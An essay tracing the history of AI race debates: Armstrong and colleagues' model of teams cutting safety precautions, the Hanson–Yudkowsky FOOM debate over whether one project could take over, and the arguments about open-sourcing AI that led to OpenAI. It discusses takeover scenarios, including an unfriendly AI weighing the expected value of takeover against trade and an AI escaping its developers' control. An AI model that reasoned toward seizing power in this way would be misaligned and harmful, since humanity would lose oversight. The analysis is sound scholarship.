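| Everyone's | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] if μ < *e*; otherwise add (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ] |

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. If neither knows anything about capabilities, *s* = 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Both take full precautions, so there is no risk of disaster.

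If each team learns its own capability, it sets *s* = *x*/2. A team of average capability (1) takes only half the possible precautions, because it suspects that its rival is stronger. The stronger of the two teams has an average capability of 4/3, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead. It cuts precautions just enough to stay ahead even if the other team takes none. In three-quarters of these races the lead is less than 1, so the leader usually takes some risk. The probability of disaster rises to 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

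The same formulas give these results for other races:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to gamble.

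### Is ignorance safer?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance was always safest. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to hurry. But complete openness can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low, as the last row of the table shows.

The finding may be compatible with arms control, even though arms control requires countries to reveal what they are doing. The dangerous information in the model is about capability, and inspectors could check whether a team was taking the precautions it had promised without publishing how close it was to success. The equilibrium also assumes that each team chooses alone, whereas a treaty is meant to let teams commit to a safer choice. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and considering such agreements, and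 noted that secrecy could make agreements harder to reach.

A recent proposal by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues relies on such an agreement. In their scenario, introduced in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on safety and on spreading the technology's power widely.

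In 2013 it was realistic to model the teams as not knowing their own chances. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores for their new models and can compare themselves with their rivals, which probably puts them closer to the last column of the table.

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured *e* or μ for a real race, and no real team can exchange one unit of safety for exactly one unit of speed. The model also assumes that the first AI will be powerful enough to make finishing second much less valuable. In a slow takeoff, the second team might still sell its product, influence the rules and learn from the leader's mistakes, so it would have less reason to take a desperate risk.

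Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to reduce the number of competitors was to encourage them to merge. If every team joined a single project, the race would end and nobody would have to cut precautions to win. But the model counts a success as 1 whether the winner shares the benefits or becomes a dictator, so it leaves out Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton. Shulman and Armstrong had been more explicit in 2011, listing permanent totalitarianism as a possible result of a national monopoly. A merger makes an accident less likely, but it gives whoever controls the remaining project an advantage that no rival could challenge.

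## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate: one project or the whole economy, 2008-2013

The race model assumed that finishing first would matter enormously, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in the last months of 2008. Both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias at the time, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, thousands of readers followed the argument. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller.

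### What they disagreed about

Both men expected AI to transform the world. On 18 November Hanson listed the points on which he thought they agreed: machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

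*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that AI would probably go through "a fast, local increase in capability". By fast he meant weeks or hours. By the end, one AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about who would grow so fast. Hanson expected rapid growth across the whole economy, with many owners and many machines, while Yudkowsky expected it in one project. People often remember the debate as one between gradual and sudden change, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. But Hanson expected the transition to take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to month.

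### UberTool and Engelbart's team

Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. Companies use tools to make better tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves especially quickly because each one helps improve the others. UberTool believes it has found such a set. It plans to spend millions improving the tools in private, sell almost nothing, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and say what would convince them the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

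Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something as important as the invention of brains. He added that he would distrust it if it talked about discounted future cash flows, because people who really believed in UberTool wouldn't talk like that. Four years earlier, he had made much the same complaint about Corwin's essay for investors.

The next day Hanson offered a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years before most of them used any of these. Engelbart had seen the potential of computers, the century's most powerful invention, earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on the right kind of self-improvement. But the tools did not make the team radically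 more productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as important ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. He didn't think Engelbart had just missed a few important ideas, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why a small team of AIs could do without such a community when UberTool could not.

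Yudkowsky found the comparison with a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He argued that a mouse might make a programmer somewhat better at his job, but it didn't design better mice. If each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, he wrote, the world might have had "a situation on our hands". Hanson replied that people had improved many things that helped them improve others, and asked why only changes to the mind should count as recursive.

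Because Engelbart's case was so favourable, his failure is good evidence about tools that people operate, but it is weaker evidence about a machine that invents by itself. Hanson also acknowledged that Engelbart never expected to take over the world.

### Three economies and a fourth

Hanson's forecast for the next economy came from the history of earlier ones. He argued that growth had been fairly steady for long periods, with rare and quick changes to a much faster rate. His estimates were roughly these:

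| Economy | Began | Doubling time | Compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years | about 280 times faster |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | 60 times faster |

If the next change speeds up growth by a factor between 60 and 280, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's estimate was somewhat faster, with a doubling time of a week to a month. Both ranges are rough guesses because they are based on only two earlier ratios. Hanson thought there was a 25% to 50% chance that the series would not continue as before.

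Judging from the history of farming and industry, Hanson thought a leading nation might gain as much power from AI as Britain had from industry. The first farmers and industrialists gained a great deal, but their lead shrank as others copied them. Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, dominated much of the world for a time without becoming its only power.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's extrapolation ignored what would cause the growth. If the next great invention were a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years. But he thought an AI that ran millions of times faster than a person and rewrote its own code should make it double far more often than once a month, so a one-month forecast couldn't fit both cases. Hanson answered that his estimate was an average over whatever the next innovation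 turned out to be. That removes the contradiction, but it also means that the estimate isn't specific to AI.

Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky distinguished between inventions and improvements to the process that produces inventions. Sexual reproduction, unlike a new species of butterfly, was an improvement to the process, because it changed how evolution works and so sped up everything that came later. Hanson took this to mean that such improvements should have caused the largest jumps in growth, but he couldn't find that pattern. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. He thought it much more likely that farming had led to writing. He also doubted that scientific thinking explained the rise of industry, since it had appeared in many earlier societies without transforming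 them.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed ordinary inventions must have small effects, and that some open up so many new possibilities that they change everything. This answers Hanson's criticism but makes Yudkowsky's theory harder to test, because an ordinary invention could now also explain a large jump in growth.

### Why a leader needs everyone else

The growth rates alone don't show that many people will share in the next economy. If one project reached the new rate a year before anyone else and doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in that year, though neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky made this calculation. Hanson still had to explain why no project could grow that fast by itself.

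Hanson's main answer was that no project is self-sufficient. During the debate he returned to his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", which argues that people wrongly imagine future space colonies, nanotechnology and AIs as self-sufficient. Modern economies have instead become more interdependent, and even the richest company buys most of what it needs from others. A firm that grew quickly would therefore have to share its gains with its suppliers, and their rate of growth would limit its own.

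On 16 November he listed conditions that affect how far one competitor finishes ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger when success depends on a few crucial choices and when earlier wins make later ones easier. It tends to be smaller when firms buy from one another, use the same standards, own shares in each other or can't keep secrets.

The number of choices matters because luck averages out over many of them. If a single coin toss decides which AI design works, about half the competitors will succeed and the rest will fail. If quality depends on a hundred tosses, about 96 per cent of competitors will get between 40 and 60 of them right, and the best will be only slightly better than the average.

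Yudkowsky accepted everything on the list and added a condition he called recursivity, how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve its means of production. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't.

Hanson also thought that knowledge mattered more than clever design. He still defended Lenat's Cyc project and its premise that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. If that was right, an AI could not pull far ahead just by redesigning itself. It would also need vast knowledge, which would be easier to share than to collect alone.

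### Would uploads share the power?

Hanson expected uploads to arrive before hand-written AI. Most experienced AI researchers he knew thought such AI was many decades away, while trends in brain scanning and computing suggested uploads were two to six decades off. In "Emulations Go Foom" he described how a market for uploads might develop.

Hanson argued that nobody would spend a trillion dollars on a project with a 1 per cent chance of success, but that dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion. Most would fail within a decade. When one finally produced a sane and cooperative upload, investors would put large sums into its rivals, and Hanson could not see how its lead could be much more than a year. The leader might make trillions of dollars but would not rule the world, because it would still have to make its uploads cheaper than human workers, get them past regulators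 and persuade employers to reorganise around them.

Shulman thought uploads could easily lead to a singleton. A company normally has to hire thousands of experts who want different things, but with uploads it could scan a few who shared its aims and run millions of copies. It could test the copies' loyalty, compare them with earlier versions and restore the originals if their values began to change. A government could do the same with soldiers and police. Shulman very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology in the hands of a private firm.

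Hanson answered that even twins fight and ideological groups split into factions, so the copies would probably not stay united. Shulman then argued that the market Hanson had described would constantly replace old uploads with better-trained ones, deleting millions of workers who had done nothing wrong. Either the workers would rebel and take their owners' wealth, or the owners would have some very reliable way to control them. But owners who could make uploads accept their own deletion could also use them to conquer the world.

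Hanson denied that such extreme control was necessary. He wrote that many societies had accepted terrible inequality and early death without becoming totalitarian, and that employers could choose people with a peaceful history, track the hardware, or offer retired uploads a slow, cheap existence in virtual reality. He said Shulman would have to explain how such ordinary precautions led to a world dictatorship. Shulman's argument doesn't prove that they would, but it does show that uploads might give one owner a large workforce whose members agree with each other. Hanson's historical comparisons are least helpful on this point, because no earlier industry had provided such a workforce.

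### Why chimpanzees didn't share in the gains

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a local takeoff was the rise of humans. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago and still share about 95 per cent of their genetic material. Yet humans build cities, and chimpanzees come nowhere near doing so.

In "Surprised by Brains", Yudkowsky imagines two observers arguing about what early humans will achieve. The Believer predicts that a group of them will soon design complicated machines in centuries instead of millions of years. The Skeptic finds this absurd. He says that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything like it, and that no single species can manage without an ecology around it. He adds that if these creatures learn to trade ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good at it and will get their share of the benefits. The Believer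 has no good reply, but he turns out to be right.

The Skeptic's arguments resemble Hanson's, and Hanson explained where he thought the comparison failed. Chimpanzees had no way to copy the better brains of humans' ancestors, because useful genes can't pass from one species to another. But people pick up each other's ideas through imitation, trade and conversation, and this had limited the lead of every human group since. Hanson wanted to know what would stop improvements from spreading between machines.

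Yudkowsky replied that nobody could install an AI's better thinking methods in a human brain. Hanson pointed out that other AIs could install them. He asked why, in a world with several AIs, the others wouldn't soon acquire each AI's discoveries, and why an unfriendly AI wouldn't prefer trade to war.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different losers. Yudkowsky had good reason to think that AIs might leave humans behind, as humans left chimpanzees behind, even if a thousand AIs freely exchanged improvements. But the chimpanzee example doesn't show that one AI would leave the other 999 behind, which his argument for a singleton required.

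### Flat or foom

Yudkowsky gave five reasons to expect sudden jumps in an AI's abilities. One improvement can make another possible, as farming led to surpluses, cities and writing. A process can feed its output back into itself. A single deep insight, such as calculus, can solve a whole class of problems. An AI might redesign the machinery it thinks with, which no human has done. And a greater intelligence would probably find shortcuts that people can't imagine, as people in the nineteenth century failed to imagine nanotechnology.

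Yudkowsky illustrated the danger of feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The outcome depends on how many further splits each one causes on average. At 0.9994, a single split leads to about 1,667 in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.0006, the figure Fermi's reactor reached, the reaction keeps growing. The radiation doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down. Someone looking only at the pile of bricks would not have expected such a small change to matter.

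Most programs that improve programs stay below the critical level. An optimising compiler, for example, makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Yudkowsky supposed that such a compiler could make itself 20 per cent faster and use the extra time to look for more improvements. It would gain another 4 per cent, then 0.8, and its total gain would never exceed 25 per cent. He thought EURISKO had stopped making progress for a similar reason, even though it could rewrite the rules it used for rewriting its rules.

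He then argued that it would be an unlikely coincidence for a self-improving AI to advance at a moderate pace. Until now, he wrote, technological progress had accelerated even though the brains behind it had stayed much the same. In a self-improving AI, progress would also change the brain. He compared this to a labourer with a wheelbarrow. If the labourer walks at a constant speed, the distance he covers grows linearly. If his speed is proportional to the distance he has already covered, that distance grows exponentially. Human progress was already accelerating without this kind of feedback, so adding it should produce something more extreme. Below a certain threshold the AI would hardly improve at all, and above it the AI would "FOOM".

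Unless something held the process near the threshold, it would stay there only by coincidence. But the speed also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose each round makes the AI 5 per cent better at finding the next improvement, so that its ability doubles after about 14 rounds. If a round takes an hour, its ability doubles in about 14 hours, which leaves governments no time to respond. If a round takes a year because the AI has to wait for new chips, doubling takes about 14 years and governments have time, even though this AI is also above the threshold.

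The economy also reinvests its output, and it has grown at a moderate rate for two centuries. Yudkowsky would answer that it had always depended on human brains that nobody could rewrite. He didn't claim he could calculate what would happen without that limit. He thought his theory could support only "loose, qualitative conclusions". One was that progress should speed up if engineers thought a million times faster, and he said he would be "downright indignant" if that turned out to be wrong.

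In "Stuck In Throat", Hanson wrote that the hardest part to believe was an AI doubling its abilities in something like an hour, because that rate was so far out of proportion to everything before it. The argument for one dominant project depended on this speed, because rivals could catch up if a takeoff lasted long enough for them to notice and respond.

### "Total Tech Wars"

On 29 November, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson turned from predicting what would happen to how believing such predictions might affect people. He argued that people can treat any conflict as a total war, and that it becomes one once a large enough group believes it is. If you think the other side wants complete victory and will never compromise, you have reason to share nothing with it, tolerate no dissent and devote everything to winning. When your opponents see this, they have reason to do the same.

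A new technology always makes some people richer and more powerful than others. Usually the winners spend their gains without hurting anyone much, because laws and property rights continue to apply. A company that expects them to apply will sell its inventions and come to depend on its customers and suppliers. But if it expects a rival to seize everything, it may keep its discoveries secret and turn them into weapons. Hanson asked everyone to "give peace a chance". He wrote that people were already too inclined to see technology as a contest in which the winner seizes everything, and that governments had wasted a great deal of money on races they thought their countries had to win.

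Yudkowsky objected strongly to the phrase "total tech war", which he thought more likely to provoke violence than anything he had written. He called such situations "winner-take-all" and considered them a fact about the technology. He distinguished three possibilities:

- **A smooth landscape.** No project can dominate the others, even if nobody shares discoveries.
- **A steep landscape.** A project that keeps its discoveries to itself can dominate, but sharing prevents this.
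- **A landscape with cliffs.** Even if everyone has shared everything so far, whoever makes the next discovery can take over.

Hanson's warning would be right only in the steep landscape, because only there would people's expectations decide the outcome. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably had a steep landscape but that AI had cliffs. This answer is precise, but it doesn't settle the original question. Hanson replied that he needed a very good argument to believe AI was so much more dangerous in this respect than any earlier technology, and that he had not yet heard one.

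Yudkowsky also thought an unfriendly AI would readily choose taking over the universe over trading with humans. He put the value to the AI of trade at 10 and of takeover at 1,000. If failure is worth nothing, even a 1 per cent chance of a successful takeover is then as good as trade. If trade is worth 500, the AI needs a chance of at least 50 per cent. The choice therefore depends on how much the AI would gain from people and other machines, which was what he and Hanson had been arguing about.

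### "Singletons Rule OK"

The next day Yudkowsky explained why a world without a single authority frightened him more than a world with one. If many powers could attack each other at any time, they would spend vast resources on defence. They would also race to colonise space, as Hanson had modelled, and the winners would be those who copied themselves fastest and cared least about anything else. The owner of a distant star system might also use its computers to torture conscious beings, and nobody could stop it. He thought that preventing such horrors required at least a few rules that applied everywhere.

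Yudkowsky didn't think a sudden takeoff was the only way to get them. If it proved impossible, he would want uploads to set up a constitutional system that a majority controlled. He asked Hanson for a similar "line of retreat", a plan for what Hanson would do if one AI really could take over.

Hanson answered that in a total war he would fight for himself, or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky said this was not a plan, and that someone who discovered the danger was real should look for ways to avoid the war. Hanson replied that, on those assumptions, he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition.

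Hanson still worried about what such a coalition would announce. Telling the world that you are building an AI that will take it over, he wrote, "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". Yudkowsky replied that he had only proposed to write a computer program and hadn't stabbed anybody in the throat, and that he cooperated with the world every time he went to the supermarket. Hanson compared the situation to a man about to step on an ant. The man doesn't see it as a war, but the ant may, and the man could get badly hurt if he has underestimated what ants can do.

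Hanson's point holds even if Yudkowsky is sincere, because other people have to judge a project by what it might do to them. A government that believed an AI company could soon rule the world would have a reason to seize it, or to attack if the company were foreign. If a single project can't take over, that conflict would be needless. But Hanson's warning is much weaker if Yudkowsky was right about the cliffs, because people would then be in danger whether or not they discussed it, and not discussing it would leave them less prepared.

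A reader with a deep fear of government also objected, commenting on *singletons rule ok* that a singleton would have absolute power however people controlled it. Yudkowsky's constitutional uploads are meant to reassure such a reader, but they rely on the majority to behave well. Miller suggested that both men might be right about different periods. Many owners might share the economy for years after the first uploads, until an intelligence explosion gave one of them the chance to take everything.

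### What each side conceded

Hanson conceded more about the consequences of a takeoff than about its likelihood. In "Stuck In Throat" he agreed that if nobody could control a superhuman AI or stop others from building one, the only reasonable strategy was to try to build a friendly one first. He accepted that a better design could make an AI grow faster. He also admitted that if one group made the last breakthrough in uploading when computers were already cheap, it could suddenly become enormously rich and use the money to gain an overwhelming military advantage.

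Yudkowsky conceded that farming had been a turning point, and that progress can accelerate exponentially without any change to the process behind it. He had also complained that economists leave it to other fields to explain where new ideas come from. Hanson and another reader pointed him to research on endogenous growth, which tries to explain how an economy produces its own innovations. He withdrew the complaint and began reading the research.

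Neither changed his mind on the main question. Hanson trusted ideas that thousands of economists had tested on many different cases, and saw little reason to prefer a theory that one person had worked out for himself. Yudkowsky thought those cases had all involved human brains, so they couldn't show what would happen when human brains weren't involved.

### The Jane Street debate

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky supported the motion and Hanson opposed it.

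*Tracing the steps* quotes Hanson's and Yudkowsky's descriptions of the question. Hanson asked whether "some small nucleus" would end up controlling all the resources, or whether the whole civilisation would take part. Yudkowsky described an AI that rewrites its own source code, and pictured it as a brain in a box in a basement.

Hanson reported on his blog that 45 people favoured Yudkowsky's side before the debate and 40 favoured his own. Afterwards, 32 favoured Yudkowsky's side and 33 favoured Hanson's. Hanson had gained relative to Yudkowsky, although he remarked that contrarians usually do well in such votes. Both sides lost supporters, so the clearest effect was perhaps to make people less sure.

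### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He set aside the comparison with farming and asked what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He described three possible answers, again using Fermi's reactor as a guide.

In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement produces less than one further improvement. Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so the return might grow only with the logarithm of the effort. For example, if the return is the base-10 logarithm of the work invested, an AI that invests 1,000 units gains 3. Adding those 3 units to the original 1,000 raises the return only to 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician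 John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries would already be gone, and the machine might cost more than hiring people.

In an "intelligence combustion", returns are slightly above the critical level, as they have been in the world economy. AIs gradually do more of the work, and growth speeds up everywhere. No single AI contributes more than a small part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it.

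In an "intelligence explosion", returns are well above the critical level and arrive quickly. The paper uses Fermi's Chicago reactor to show why speed matters. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared only after a delay, and the reaction would have died out without them, so it took two minutes to double. If it had reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006 without needing the delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster, and Fermi could not have controlled it.

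An AI that needs new chip factories before it can improve has to wait for them, much as a reactor that depends on delayed neutrons has to wait for those, but an AI that can rewrite its software, or buy or steal the use of other people's computers, doesn't. This is a better answer to More's old objection about the physical world than the one Yudkowsky gave in 1998. He now had to show only that an AI could go a long way before it needed a new factory, not that factories would be fast, though how far it could go was still unknown.

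Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns would be high came from human evolution. If better brains became exponentially harder to produce, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans might have taken ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It suggests that there was no barrier just below human intelligence, but it can't rule out one a little above it, and what is difficult for natural selection may differ from what is difficult for engineers.

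The paper also helps show why estimates of returns can't settle whether one AI would pull ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky asked whether returns could be above the critical level for one AI, or for "a global population of AIs" improving together. Either would be an intelligence explosion, but in the second case no AI has to pull ahead. Hanson could therefore accept very high returns as long as discoveries continued to spread.

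### How the two men have scored it since

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the debate when neural networks began to succeed. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days it could win by a hundred games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a simple and general method had overtaken centuries of human knowledge so quickly. He added that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position was.

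Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. A program that sorts lists, for example, is far better at it than any person. Together these tools had not come close to general intelligence, and he saw no reason to think one more would be enough.

Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued about large language models, which were more general. In March 2023 Yudkowsky told Lex Fridman in an interview that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected this kind of technology to become. Hanson wrote the same month that he still found a foom very unlikely, because it required an AI to discover a way of improving itself that was far better than anything its competitors had, worked for almost every kind of task, and went unnoticed by its owners until it was too late. He came to see much of the fear of AI as a fear of the future in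 general, since our descendants will probably have different values from ours whether or not they are machines.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's smaller predictions, with mixed results. Yudkowsky was closer on design, since a few general methods for learning from data now do what Hanson thought would take many specialised parts. Cyc, which Hanson had defended, never became the shared foundation he hoped for. Hanson was closer on how the industry would work. The leading projects are enormous, sell their products to millions of people, and depend on others for chips, investment and text. Nobody built these systems in a basement, and their makers have found it hard to keep rivals from copying them.

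Yudkowsky has since moved his scenario from a basement to a company's huge data centre, a setting that Hanson's view of the industry would suggest. In the story that Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their 2025 book, the company's AI still escapes everyone's control and destroys humanity, and competition from other companies doesn't save anyone.

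## Publish the design or keep it closed? From open-source proposals to OpenAI, 2004-2026

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts both depended on how fast discoveries would spread between projects. Developers can influence that by publishing their work or keeping it secret. Yudkowsky had dropped his own open-source plan by 2001, but others who took the singularity seriously still thought AI would be safest if everyone could read the design.

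### Many eyes and a wide defence

In April 2000 the futurist Jamais Cascio debated Bill Joy, who wanted an international regime to control AI and nanotechnology much as governments control nuclear weapons. Cascio thought this would only drive the research into secret agencies, political movements and large corporations. *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004) proposed publishing the research instead.

Cascio drew a comparison with computer viruses. When anyone can read a program's source code, a few people use it to write viruses, but many more use it to find and fix the flaws that viruses exploit. He expected the same of AI and biotechnology. He also imagined a "CivilDefense@Home" project, in which air-quality monitors would send their data to millions of home computers, which could identify a biological attack faster than a few overloaded supercomputers. He accepted that terrorists and dictators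 would misuse open research, but pointed out that restrictions had not kept dangerous technology away from them.

The comparison supports Cascio as long as a defence can spread faster than an attack. A programmer can write a repair in a day and send it to millions of machines. But if an AI could take control within a week, volunteers would have very little time to respond, however many had read its code. Cascio expected technology to outpace society more and more as the singularity approached. He used this to argue against slow bureaucracies, but the same problem would affect volunteers.

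Hibbard made a more political case in his 2008 workshop paper *Open Source AI*. He compared AI designers with elected officials and company directors, who make decisions for other people and may be tempted to serve themselves. He argued that anyone who designs or pays for a superhuman AI acts for all of humanity "whether they like it or not", and that the public could check for corruption only if it could see the design. He also thought openness would reassure people that they had a part in the decision and make the political argument over AI less hostile.

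Hibbard also had a technical reason for favoring publication. In 2006 Yudkowsky and Shane Legg debated whether anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly. Legg had a proof that nobody can establish in advance what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg, because an AI has to carry out its intentions in the physical world. Without a guarantee, he thought, the next best thing was for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Even if a proof was possible, other mathematicians would need to check it for mistakes.

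Hibbard's evidence that openness works came mostly from his own career. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he described as the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation. Its users were more generous and helpful than he expected. He called this evidence anecdotal, and users of scientific software had little reason to harm each other with it.

The main objection to publishing a design is that in a hard takeoff, the first to take off wins. If an unsafe AI is easier to build than a safe one, publication then helps whoever is least careful. Hibbard replied, as he had argued before, that the takeoff would start slowly enough for democratic governments to notice, and that they had enough resources to win a race based on an open design. His 2003 draft law had proposed controls on powerful chips, which would have made an open design less dangerous because outlaws could read it but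 might not be able to run it. The 2008 paper doesn't mention these controls.

He also rejected the usual comparison with nuclear secrets. He wrote that using nuclear weapons destroys wealth and legitimacy, so an elite that controls them has good reasons not to use them, but one that controls a superintelligence could use it selfishly every day and become richer and more powerful.

### Legg and DeepMind

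Legg is the most direct link between these debates and a leading laboratory. He had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind, and he argued with Yudkowsky about Friendliness again in 2008. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Institute's summit that August, where they met Peter Thiel, a donor to the institute who became one of DeepMind's first investors.

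Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to press reports, the founders had insisted that Google set up an ethics board and not use their technology for military purposes. Google never announced who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it restrained anybody. The reported terms put conditions on Google's control of the technology, but some people in Silicon Valley wanted advanced AI to have a different owner.

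### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces this message and many that followed.

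In June he described the mission as building the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment", because a future with distributed power seemed safest to him. He also proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it for the good of the world whenever that wasn't obvious. The five would be himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Although the plan was meant to distribute power, it would have started by giving these five people a great deal of it. OpenAI did not adopt that board.

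Altman and Musk announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on promising $1 billion because the $100 million first planned would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever others didn't give. He eventually contributed $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Altman said anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people together restrain the few who are dangerous. He thought a single overwhelmingly powerful AI would be worse. In 1998, Chislenko and Brin had hoped for a similar balance of power. Like them, Altman assumed the AIs would be roughly equal in power when they met.

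### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's announcement, argued that Altman and Musk were worrying about the wrong danger. Alexander was more afraid of an AI that nobody controlled. He thought that if anyone could control the first superintelligence, even Dr. Evil, the outcome would be better than he had any right to expect.

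Following Bostrom, Alexander imagined a race between two researchers. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is confident that it is safe, while Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral has less work to do, so Dr. Good needs a large lead. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries before he finishes testing, Dr. Amoral can download them, switch the machine on and win.

Suppose Dr. Good has a working design and needs three more years to make it safe, while Dr. Amoral is four years from a design of his own. If Dr. Good keeps his work secret, he finishes a year ahead. If he publishes, Dr. Amoral can start immediately, three years before Dr. Good is ready. But if Dr. Amoral is only two years from a design, he finishes first even if Dr. Good keeps his work secret. Secrecy changes who finishes first only when the careful side's lead is longer than the time it needs for safety, but Alexander had heard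 that competition between the laboratories was becoming fierce.

He conceded that openness made sense if progress was slow and AIs were easy to control, because it would stop one owner from becoming too powerful. His example of a hard takeoff was an AI that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. He thought this was plausible because, as Yudkowsky had argued, human abilities had appeared suddenly by the standards of evolution. If it happened, giving everyone an AI would be pointless, since there would be hardly any time between the first useful AI and the loss of control. If a fast takeoff produced an obedient AI, Dr. Evil would be a real danger, which was another reason not to share the research with him.

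Alexander's argument is strongest on accidents and much less convincing where he dismisses the fear of a single owner. He expected governments to break up a company that grew too powerful, and wrote that even Google taking over the world would be far less bad than human extinction. He may be right that extinction is worse, but Bostrom had already explained that a bad singleton might last forever. A reader who thinks permanent tyranny is much more likely than an uncontrolled AI could accept most of Alexander's reasoning and still prefer OpenAI's plan.

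### The email of 2 January 2016

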